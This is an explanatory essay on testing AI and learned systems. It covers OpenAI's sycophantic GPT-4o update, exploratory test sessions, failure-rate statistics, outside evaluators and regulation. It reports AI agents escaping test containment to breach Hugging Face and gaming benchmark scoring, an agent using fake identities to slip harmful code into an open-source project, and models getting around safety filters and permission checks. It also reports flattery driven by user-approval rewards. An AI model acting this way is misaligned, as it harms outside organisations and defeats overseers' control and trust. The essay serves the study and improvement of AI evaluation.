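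The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer to be agreed with. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Both diagnoses were made after the event, and retraining the model without the thumbs signal would provide stronger evidence.

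Before release, the update went through four kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations used fixed datasets to measure mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- Safety evaluations could block a release, but dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- Expert testers talked freely with the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", looking for problems that the other tests might miss.
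- An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions and usage with those of people who had the old one.

The offline results generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail, based on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had produced many candidate versions, and they tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores with users. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

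The expert testers were less happy. OpenAI reports that some felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but that their hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. Employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. The difference matters because it is easier to excuse OpenAI for overriding a vague feeling than for overriding a specific warning about sycophancy.

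OpenAI's release process included no confirmatory test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were working on related tests, and its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The company relied on its good metrics over what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers.

Complaints began almost immediately. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further and lose improvements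 in mathematics, science and coding. A test that only compared HH with its predecessor would therefore have used a baseline that already had some of the same fault.

### How much weight the testers deserved

Commenting on OpenAI's second account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. One good reason to agree is that the A/B test measured much the same thing as the training had rewarded, so it was not the independent evidence for HH that it appeared to be. A model trained partly to win users' approval will tend to do well when users say which model they like. If their approval is a poor guide to good advice, the training and the test will both be wrong in the same direction, and adding more users to the test won't help. The expert testers used a different oracle, since they judged the answers against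 the Model Spec and their own sense of how an assistant should behave.

One correct warning is still weak evidence that such warnings are generally reliable. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers always feel uneasy about the faulty ones. If they also feel uneasy about half of the sound updates, an update that makes them uneasy has only an 18 per cent chance of being faulty. If they feel uneasy about one sound update in ten, the chance is 53 per cent. In its account of the April update, OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about sound updates, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

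Even 18 per cent would have justified another test before hundreds of millions of people received the update. The testers could have written several hundred messages in which the user was plainly wrong or the plan plainly bad, and compared the old and new versions' answers with those of a model known to be less flattering. That would have tested their suspicion on new conversations. A favourable A/B result couldn't do this, because nobody had designed the A/B test to detect flattery.

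OpenAI's own conclusion was stronger. It promised to treat problems of behaviour, including personality and deception, as reasons to block a release, and to do so on the basis of qualitative signals even when the A/B results were good. It also said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give more weight to interactive testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before its release
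- announce small updates and explain their known limitations

The company made these promises about its process a week after the update. Whether they worked would depend on how often testers later blocked an update, and on what happened when the commercial figures supported an update that testers opposed.

That conflict continued after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Experts who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries considered the new model safer, but some users found it cold. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users objected, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT had told employees that users weren't connecting with the safer version. The announcement linked to a goal of raising daily use by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

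### Tests that harmed outside organisations

An AI agent that can run programs may do damage during the test itself, whereas nobody outside the company was affected when testers found HH too flattering in a conversation. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity abilities of several models when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

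The accounts of the agents' purpose differ slightly. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass a benchmark. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation calculated their scores. In both Fortune's and METR's accounts, the agents were trying to succeed in the test by means its designers had not intended.

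The behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and the company called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several cases in which models exploited security flaws and left their test environments. As with the flattering update, someone could have noticed the problem by reading what the models did, regardless of their scores.

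At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the news agency Anadolu reported. OpenAI then stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported.

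These incidents complicate the case for testing in hard conditions. A tester learns more about what a model can do by removing its safeguards, giving it a difficult goal and letting it act for a long time, but each of these also increases the damage it can do if it escapes. The evaluation revealed a dangerous tendency before OpenAI released the model that was mainly responsible, but some of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Anyone deciding whether to run such a test should therefore consider the likely harm to outsiders and how to contain it.

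### What incident reports leave out

Fair criticism of a missed test has to rest on what people could have known at the time, because the right test seems obvious after an incident. We now know that the Cruise car needed testing with a person on the ground beside a mislabelled lane edge, but before the crash that was one of an enormous number of possible combinations. OpenAI is easier to criticise, because its specification named sycophancy and its testers had noticed something wrong. For Cruise, there is little public evidence about which tests the engineers had considered.

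Reports of harm also rarely include the number of people or trials exposed to the risk. The *New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases justify an investigation but don't give a rate, because the reporters were looking for such cases and couldn't count all the others. The April update can't be blamed for all the cases, since it was in full use for only a few days and ChatGPT had behaved similarly before and afterwards.

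OpenAI could estimate how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania because it had everyone's conversations. After it released GPT-5, it analysed a statistical sample and found such signs in 0.07 per cent of users, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. With 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that would be 560,000. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them, too few to visibly affect an average satisfaction score. The figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's condition. To find out, OpenAI would need a comparison, for example between similar users who had received different versions.

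Companies usually control the evidence as well. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended just before its car hit the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees already knew the car had dragged the pedestrian when the company met regulators the next day, though it did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. The firm interviewed no regulators, and Exponent relied on data from Cruise. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, noted that much of Exponent's analysis was blacked out in the published version.

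An outside investigator helps less if the company sets the limits of the investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published 91 pages on the Hugging Face attack. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their report is independent evidence about how the agents worked together that week. Readers depend mainly on OpenAI for what happened in May and June, when the warning signs appeared.

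Incident reports omit failures that testing prevented. OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April update and discarded most after intelligence and safety tests. Some of the discarded versions may have been worse than HH, but nobody outside the company used them, so they produced no complaints or incident report. A collection of incidents therefore contains only cases in which testing failed or its results were ignored, and can't be used to calculate how often testing works. Developers could supply part of the missing evidence by publishing how many candidates each stage of review rejected, and why.

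## How an exploratory test is run and its findings turned into fixed checks

Suppose 40 robots carry goods around a warehouse, and a learned navigation model guides them by the markings on the floor. Every weekend the developer retrains the model on the past week's trips. The warehouse has started to repaint its floors, and in some places the old lines show through the new ones. The specification doesn't say what a robot should do when an old line and a new one lead in different directions, and a robot that follows the wrong one could drive into a walkway. The developer's testers decide to explore this risk first.

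They could also have picked a risk from reports of near misses, or run last week's and this week's models on the same recorded trips and looked at where the routes differed.

### Writing a charter

The tester first writes a charter, a short statement of what the session will investigate, with what means and for how long:

> Explore junctions where old and new lines conflict, using the simulator and photographs of the repainted bays, to find out when a robot enters a walkway. Spend ninety minutes on this, and leave out wet floors and camera faults.

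For *Checklists to Support Test Charter Design in Exploratory Testing* (2017), Ghazi, Garigapati and Petersen interviewed nine practitioners and collected 35 things a charter may contain. These include known risks, earlier bugs, the oracle, the conditions for stopping, and anything the product must never do. A charter with all 35 would be nearly a script, and the researchers warn that each added detail leaves less room to explore. They did not test which contents lead to better sessions, so their list works best as a set of reminders.

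### Containing the test

The tester then considers what the session could damage. She starts in the simulator. If a failure needs checking on a real robot, she will use a closed-off bay, limit the robot to walking pace and have a colleague hold the emergency stop. She also keeps the session's runs out of the weekend's retraining data. Otherwise the next model would learn from floors that don't exist, and her test cases would no longer be new to it.

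AI agents with access to computers are harder to contain, as the Hugging Face breach showed. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs, 17 of them involving Claude Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, using fake identities to win over its maintainer. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's safeguards. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its outside testing partners had also seen models exceed a test's intended limits.

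After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its most capable models and began monitoring all their tool use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The monitoring alerts people who can stop a run, but this helps only if they respond before the damage is done.

### Running the session

The tester begins with an old arrow pointing left and a new one pointing right, and the robot follows the new arrow. She fades the new arrow until it is barely visible, and the robot slows but still turns right. Next she draws a new dashed line, which marks the edge of a walkway, across an old solid line. The robot follows the old line into the walkway. She deletes the arrows, and the robot does the same. When she makes the old line fainter than the new one, the robot stays out of the walkway. She now suspects the model follows whichever line is brighter.

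During the session she records the versions of the model and the simulator, the floor images, the random numbers used in each run, and the runs that went well. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks for similar detail in reports on AI models, including the tools a model had and how much computation it could use. Both can greatly change the result. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, raising a model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the higher limit.

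### Session-based test management

A manager with several testers working like this can easily lose track of what they have covered. Jonathan Bach and his brother James had this problem while leading an exploratory team for a demanding client, and devised session-based test management to solve it. Jonathan Bach's *Session-Based Test Management* (2000) defines a session as an uninterrupted block of testing with a charter and a report that someone else can review. His team's sessions lasted about 90 minutes.

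The report, called a session sheet, contains the charter, the tester's notes, the bugs she found and any questions about the project. She also estimates what share of her time she spent on testing, investigating bugs and setting up, and how much she spent away from the charter. Bach encouraged testers to leave the charter if they came across something important. The three shares in his article's sample sheet are 65, 25 and 20 per cent, which add up to 110, so these estimates are rough.

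The manager then goes through the sheet with the tester. They discuss what happened, what she achieved, what got in the way, what remains to be done and how she feels about it. If she spent the whole session on something outside the charter, the manager rewrites the charter to match her work and saves the original for another session.

The sheets also help with planning. Bach expected about three sessions a day from each tester, but over two months they averaged two, so he concluded that something was keeping them from testing. In his example, a team can run 200 sessions in four weeks. If the product has 25 areas and gets two new versions a week, the team can give each area only one session per version.

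This makes exploratory work accountable in that a manager can find out who tested what and for how long, but it doesn't show whether the testing was any good. Bach admits that a persuasive tester could mislead the manager, and that the method is a heavy burden on managers. When his team tried dropping the discussions, the session sheets became poor and the numbers meaningless.

### Deciding when to stop

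A session ends when its time runs out, but the tester should end it sooner if the containment fails. Bach told testers who were getting nowhere to abandon the session and start another. Deciding when to stop running sessions on a risk is harder, because a search steered by the tester gives no upper bound on the failure rate when it finds nothing.

A formula published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953 gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. The chance is about equal to the share of failures so far that are the only one of their kind. If the testers have found 20 failures and four are one-offs, the chance is about 20 per cent. The formula assumes that failures turn up at random. A tester who keeps varying a known failure will lower the figure without covering anything new, so the team should apply the formula to sessions with different charters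 and testers.

### From one failure to a failure rate

The robot's testers stop exploring when they have a suspicion worth measuring. A colleague reproduces the failure from the tester's record, then removes the shelves, the other robots and the remaining markings one at a time, keeping each change only if the robot still fails. This leaves an empty floor where a bright old line crosses a fainter new one.

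The team also has to decide what the robot should have done. It adds a rule to the specification: where lines conflict, the robot must stay out of the walkway, and it may stop and call an operator. A run now fails if any part of the robot crosses the new line.

The team's hypothesis is that the robot fails in more than 1 per cent of runs at junctions like this, which is the most the company accepts in any one context. To test it, a program creates 200 new variants. It picks the angle, brightness, lighting and speed at random from the ranges found in the repainted bays, and it uses none of the cases from the session. (A developer of language models might use Petri for the exploration and Bloom for this step.)

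The team fixes the number of variants beforehand so that it can't stop as soon as the result looks good. A model with a true failure rate of 6 per cent has a 19 per cent chance of failing at most once in the first 50 variants. If the team stopped there, it would measure a failure rate of 2 per cent or less.

The robot fails in 12 of the 200 variants, or 6 per cent. The 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a percentage like this, contains every true rate p for which

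|0.06 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/200)

This gives a range of about 3.5 to 10.2 per cent. The whole range is above 1 per cent, so the result supports the hypothesis.

To check the cause, the team deletes the old line and reruns the same variants. The 12 that had failed now pass, and one that had passed now fails. If the old line made no difference, a split of at least 12 to 1 in that direction would happen only about once in 600 times.

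The 6 per cent rate applies only to these junctions. The robots make 6,000 trips a day, and about one trip in 5,000 currently crosses such a junction. At 6 per cent, a robot would enter a walkway about once every two weeks, with the interval ranging from once every 8 days to once every 24. If the repainting makes such junctions ten times as common, we would expect about five entries a week.

### Turning the findings into regression tests

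The team splits the 200 variants into two halves. The engineers may study and train on the first half, which contains seven of the failures. These variants also become regression tests for every weekly model. The second half, with five failures, stays out of training, and the engineers see only how many of its variants fail. The team keeps near copies in the same half so that the model doesn't train on near copies of variants in the second half.

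Passing the 12 cases that the old model failed is weak evidence of a repair. A new model that still failed 6 per cent of the time, but on unrelated cases, would pass about 11 of them. Passing a case is even weaker evidence if the engineers have trained on it. The reserved half of the variants gives better evidence, but still not much. Suppose the next model fails two of those variants instead of five, with three corrected and none broken. If retraining were as likely to break a case as to correct one, all three changes would be corrections one time in eight.

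The team needs to test 300 new variants without a failure to show that the rate is now below 1 per cent. The program can create these on demand, so keeping the program may be more useful than keeping any particular variant. The team also has to replace the reserved half from time to time, because it learns a little about those variants each time it uses them to choose between models.

A robot that stopped at every junction would pass all these tests, so the team adds ordinary junctions where stopping counts as a failure. OpenAI similarly checks that a model which refuses harmful requests doesn't also refuse harmless ones.

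### How machine-learning teams test in practice

Many teams don't have such a varied set of fixed tests. Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, read the test code of 11 open-source projects, which included systems for vision, language and recommendations. The projects tested 17 properties between them, but only 20 to 30 per cent of these often. The common ones were correctness, consistency and efficiency. Fairness accounted for 6 per cent of tests in recommendation systems and 3.9 per cent in vision systems. Security and privacy accounted for 2 per cent or less wherever the projects tested them.

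Some of the tests allow a margin around the expected result, because a learned system may give slightly different numbers each time. Openja and colleagues cite an earlier study in which up to a quarter of the checks in deep-learning libraries did this. The robot's tests need a margin too, because its path varies a little from run to run.

The study found few fixed tests for fairness or security in the eleven projects, but that is a small sample, and companies may test their products differently. The study also can't show how much exploring these teams did, because an exploratory session leaves no test code unless somebody turns its findings into fixed tests.

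### What AI developers do before release

The largest AI developers combine fixed tests with open-ended ones, and their methods resemble the robot team's in several ways. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of these jailbreaks came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming.

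Astra refused more of the fixed jailbreaks than its predecessors did. Part of that gap arises because the prompts were designed to beat earlier models, and OpenAI says the older models' lower scores are expected for this reason. OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers, which change their approach after each answer, are more informative about new attacks. Astra passes these tests only if it resists every attempt up to a set number. This standard is demanding because a model with a 1 per cent chance of failing on each attempt would resist all of 100 independent attempts only 37 per cent of the time.

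Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports fixed tests, an automated audit of behaviour and monitoring of the model's use inside the company. The monitoring caught the model getting around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or starting other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it covered. A test of 200 typical tasks would have had at most a 2 per cent chance of including such a case.

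One of Anthropic's fixed tests, on running influence campaigns, was no longer hard enough to be useful. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test's targets were simulated people and the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too near the top to tell models apart.

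### Outside testers

Developers run most of these tests themselves, and they have commercial reasons to release a model on time. Outside testers can reduce this conflict of interest if they have enough time and access, and can publish what they find. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, for example, reports tests by the US and UK governments' AI institutes and the security company Irregular. It also describes a scheme that pays people for finding ways to get dangerous biological help from the model.

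The time outside testers get varies widely. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation that a blogger made with a language model's help and partly checked, covers only models with published figures. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three weeks evaluating it. AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, enough for nine sessions per tester at the three a day Bach hoped for. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments would have taken too long. According to AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, substantially new systems often need at least 20 business days.

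Outside evaluators need the right to publish as much as they need time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. A Reuters article in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over outside evaluators in early October. Anthropic disputed part of this, saying that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new ones.

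Later that month Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA). The access excluded customer data and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators start with narrower investigations and need approval to publish.

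In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. The team can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may report any refusal to confirm. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

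Developers also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work of Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

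An evaluator can still criticise a developer it depends on for access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the section on AI research in one of Anthropic's risk reports did not "adequately" support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. But readers can't tell how often evaluators soften a finding to keep their access.

Containment failures can also reduce outside testing. eWeek reports that after AISI tested Mythos 5, Anthropic didn't let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, though Anthropic said it was working to widen access.

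### Who can delay a release

Outside testers can influence a release, but the developer still decides. Anthropic says these testers' results contribute to its launch decisions. OpenAI has added alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it widely.

OpenAI's board also has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said that the committee had formally requested two delays, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had resisted. The campaign notes that the public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee, so it is hard to tell whether exploratory findings count as much as failed fixed tests, which was the problem with the GPT-4o update.

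### When the list of fixed tests keeps growing

Each successful session gives the robot's team more tests to maintain. If the team adds 20 a week, it will have 2,080 after two years. Computers can run these overnight, but people have to look into the failures, and some tests will fail only because a shelf has moved or the warehouse map has changed. If 2 per cent fail for such reasons each week and each takes 20 minutes to sort out, the work comes to about 14 hours, or nine sessions. Two testers who each manage two sessions a day have 20 a week, so this would take up nearly half their time for exploring.

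The loss is easy to overlook because the number of tests passed goes up every week, and nobody counts the failures that a session that was never run would have found. *A census of risk*, a chapter from a Packt book on testing, argues that detailed test cases take a lot of typing to record mostly obvious information, and that the rest soon goes out of date.

A team can keep the list shorter by storing a few cases for each cause instead of every failure. It can also retire tests that every recent model passes, as OpenAI did with two of its tests for malicious instructions hidden in other material. Retiring a test is risky for a system that keeps learning, because later training may bring an old fault back. The robot's team could run its retired tests once a month instead of once a week. It could also set aside ten sessions for each new model and not allow anyone to use them for maintenance.

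## What rules and official guidance require when systems change

The warehouse team could decide for itself what to retest after each weekly update. Developers of driverless cars, weapons and medical software have less freedom, because a regulator or a military customer makes some of those decisions. Some official documents are binding, while others are guidance or voluntary standards, which describe good practice without requiring it. The table compares the main ones in four fields. The EU has two rows because its AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots.

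| Field | What to confirm | What to explore | What triggers retesting | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles (ISO 21448) | Risk is acceptably low in known hazardous scenarios | Hazardous scenarios nobody has listed | A change to the function, or a new hazard found on the road | No, unless a law or contract requires it |
| US defence | The system meets its design requirements, and updates keep critical safety features intact | Unanticipated behaviour | A change to the system or its environment | Yes for weapons with autonomous functions; otherwise mostly guidance |
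| US medical devices with a change plan | Each update meets the plan's criteria | Mainly side effects of the planned changes | Every planned change; a change outside the plan may also need a new FDA review | The law and the authorised plan, yes; FDA guidance, no |
| EU, high-risk systems | Performance meets thresholds set beforehand | Foreseeable risks, and problems that appear in use | A "substantial modification" | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
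| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Results of standardised evaluations | Weaknesses, through adversarial testing | No single trigger, because the duty continues | Yes, since August 2025 |

### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken, as in the Cruise crash. It sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

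| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car follows another on a dry road | Low sun blinds the car's camera |
| Unknown | A harmless situation that nobody has listed | Before October 2023, the car pulls over with a person underneath |

The work on known hazardous scenarios is largely confirmatory. Engineers list the conditions that could trigger a hazard, test the car in them, and improve it until the remaining risk meets a criterion they set beforehand. They can also restrict its use, for example by keeping it off the road in heavy fog. Both remedies move scenarios into the known safe group.

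Engineers have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example with long drives on public roads and simulations that vary conditions at random. Once they find one, it becomes a known hazardous scenario and they can address it. Some unknown scenarios may remain, and the standard requires the developer to argue that their risk is acceptable, for example by showing that the car has driven a target distance without a hazardous event. For deaths, that distance could be hundreds of millions of miles, as in the RAND calculation. A target for more frequent events, such as needless hard braking, is easier to test but gives only indirect evidence about deaths.

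The number of discoveries is a poor measure of progress because of the "debugger's nightmare" that Frankl and colleagues describe. Retraining can make a known safe scenario hazardous again, so scenarios in the safe group need regression tests after each update. Under the standard, engineers return to the affected analysis and tests when the function changes or when they discover a new hazard after the cars are in use.

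ISO 21448 is voluntary unless a contract or a national rule requires it. US law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a safety defect, as Cruise did.

### Defence

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is guidance, but it reproduces binding rules from Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons with autonomous functions. The directive requires testing before fielding to include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, which arises when parts of a system interact. It therefore makes exploration compulsory for these weapons but doesn't specify how much.

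After a weapon's initial operational test, any change to the system must be appropriately tested to ensure that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. Testers must identify any new operating states, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests of each one. A change in how the system switches between operating states may require a new operational test of the whole system. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing, since a weapon can become unreliable without any change to its software.

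For systems that learn in use, the Department of Defense guidebook warns that test results are only a "snapshot". It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers would need to decide whether this behavior is sensible and how it affects missions across other brown ground. Such a vehicle may also forget how to handle important situations that are too rare for it to practice in everyday use. Tests drawn only from everyday use would probably miss that loss.

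The guidebook recommends several kinds of test in hard contexts. In boundary testing, a program searches a simulation for places where the system's behaviour changes rapidly, and testers then concentrate their real-world tests there. In failure path testing, testers give the system invalid inputs or cut its network connection to see whether it fails safely, and then add those cases to the regression tests. Because complete testing before deployment is often impossible, the guidebook also recommends that red teams keep attacking the system after it enters service.

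*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to approve systems that are too dangerous to test fully in the real world and too complex to simulate convincingly. The report is from the Institute for Defense Analyses and is not official policy. It compares such a system to a trainee surgeon, who starts with low-risk tasks under supervision and says what she would do in harder cases. The military would likewise field the system's least risky useful capability first and have the system record "shadow" decisions, meaning what it would have done with its other capabilities.

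For example, an uncrewed fighter aircraft might at first be approved only for reconnaissance. On each flight, it would record when it would have used electronic attack, such as jamming, and against what target. If evaluators found those decisions sound, they could approve electronic attack on condition that a person authorised each use. Further approvals would add riskier capabilities and reduce supervision step by step.

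Shadow decisions are made in real conditions and do no harm, but they aren't carried out, so evaluators can't observe their consequences. If the aircraft would have jammed a radar, the record can't show how the radar's operators would have responded or what the aircraft would have done next. The situations also come from reconnaissance flights, which may seldom resemble an attack. Even a long run of sound decisions would be evidence only about first decisions in situations like those. Evaluators would still need simulations or supervised trials to test what happens after the first decision.

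Porter and colleagues advise the department against systems that learn continuously during operations. They prefer that each system save its new experiences for periodic retraining, so that people can check the data and test one new version for the whole fleet. If the department insists on continuous learning, they suggest three levels of checks. Each unit would regularly run simple tests of critical behaviour, an expert would run more detailed tests less often, and formally tested upgrades would make all the systems consistent again.

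They also propose testing how well a system learns. Each developer would get the same amount of data, time and money to teach its system a new task. Testers would then measure the system's performance on that task and check that its old skills hadn't suffered. This would be a confirmatory test of learning, and the limits would stop a developer from making its system look more adaptable by using more resources.

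### Medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission. FDA guidance on devices that use AI recommends a plan with three parts:

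- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test each change against set criteria and release it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

Suppose a program finds 90 per cent of the tumours in a test set of chest scans. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it on images from three new scanners, provided that each version still finds at least 88 per cent in scans kept out of training. If the manufacturer also wants the program to detect broken ribs, it needs to apply to the FDA again.

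The combined effect of the changes needs attention because small losses add up. If the protocol compared each version only with the one before and allowed a loss of 2 percentage points each time, five updates could lower the program's performance by 10 points, to 80 per cent. A fixed minimum of 88 per cent prevents that, and so does comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed.

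A plan is mainly a confirmatory tool and works best when the manufacturer can predict what a change will affect. Retraining on images from new scanners might leave the overall figure at 90 per cent but make the program worse at finding tumours in patients with pacemakers. The manufacturer would see this in the protocol's results only if the protocol required separate results for those patients. A manufacturer could add exploratory sessions to the protocol to look for such side effects before each release.

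The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan limits what the manufacturer may do without a new review. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside its plan, or skips the plan's tests, can't rely on the plan's authorisation.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must test these systems against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and monitor them after sale. Before selling a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this assessment itself.

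According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if it stays with the same user. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. A change of intended purpose also counts. (A recital helps people interpret the law but creates no duty by itself.)

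If a system keeps learning after sale, the resulting changes don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and covered them in the original assessment and technical documents. This resembles the FDA's approach, but a provider may struggle to predict what a system will learn from its users. It can specify which parts may change and how far measured performance may move, but it can't list every resulting behaviour. The household agents described earlier, for example, became less safe after learning only from harmless tasks. Under such limits, a provider would have detected that decline only if its tests included harmful requests.

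None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products such as medical devices or machinery will be covered from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as the law firm CMS (2026) notes. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce that risk. The Act now requires part of what OpenAI and Anthropic already did voluntarily. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.

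The rules are weaker when one company modifies another's model. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, the company making the change generally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Jan Betley and colleagues made models broadly malicious by training them on just 6,000 examples, which would take a tiny fraction of that threshold. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

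### The case for fixed criteria

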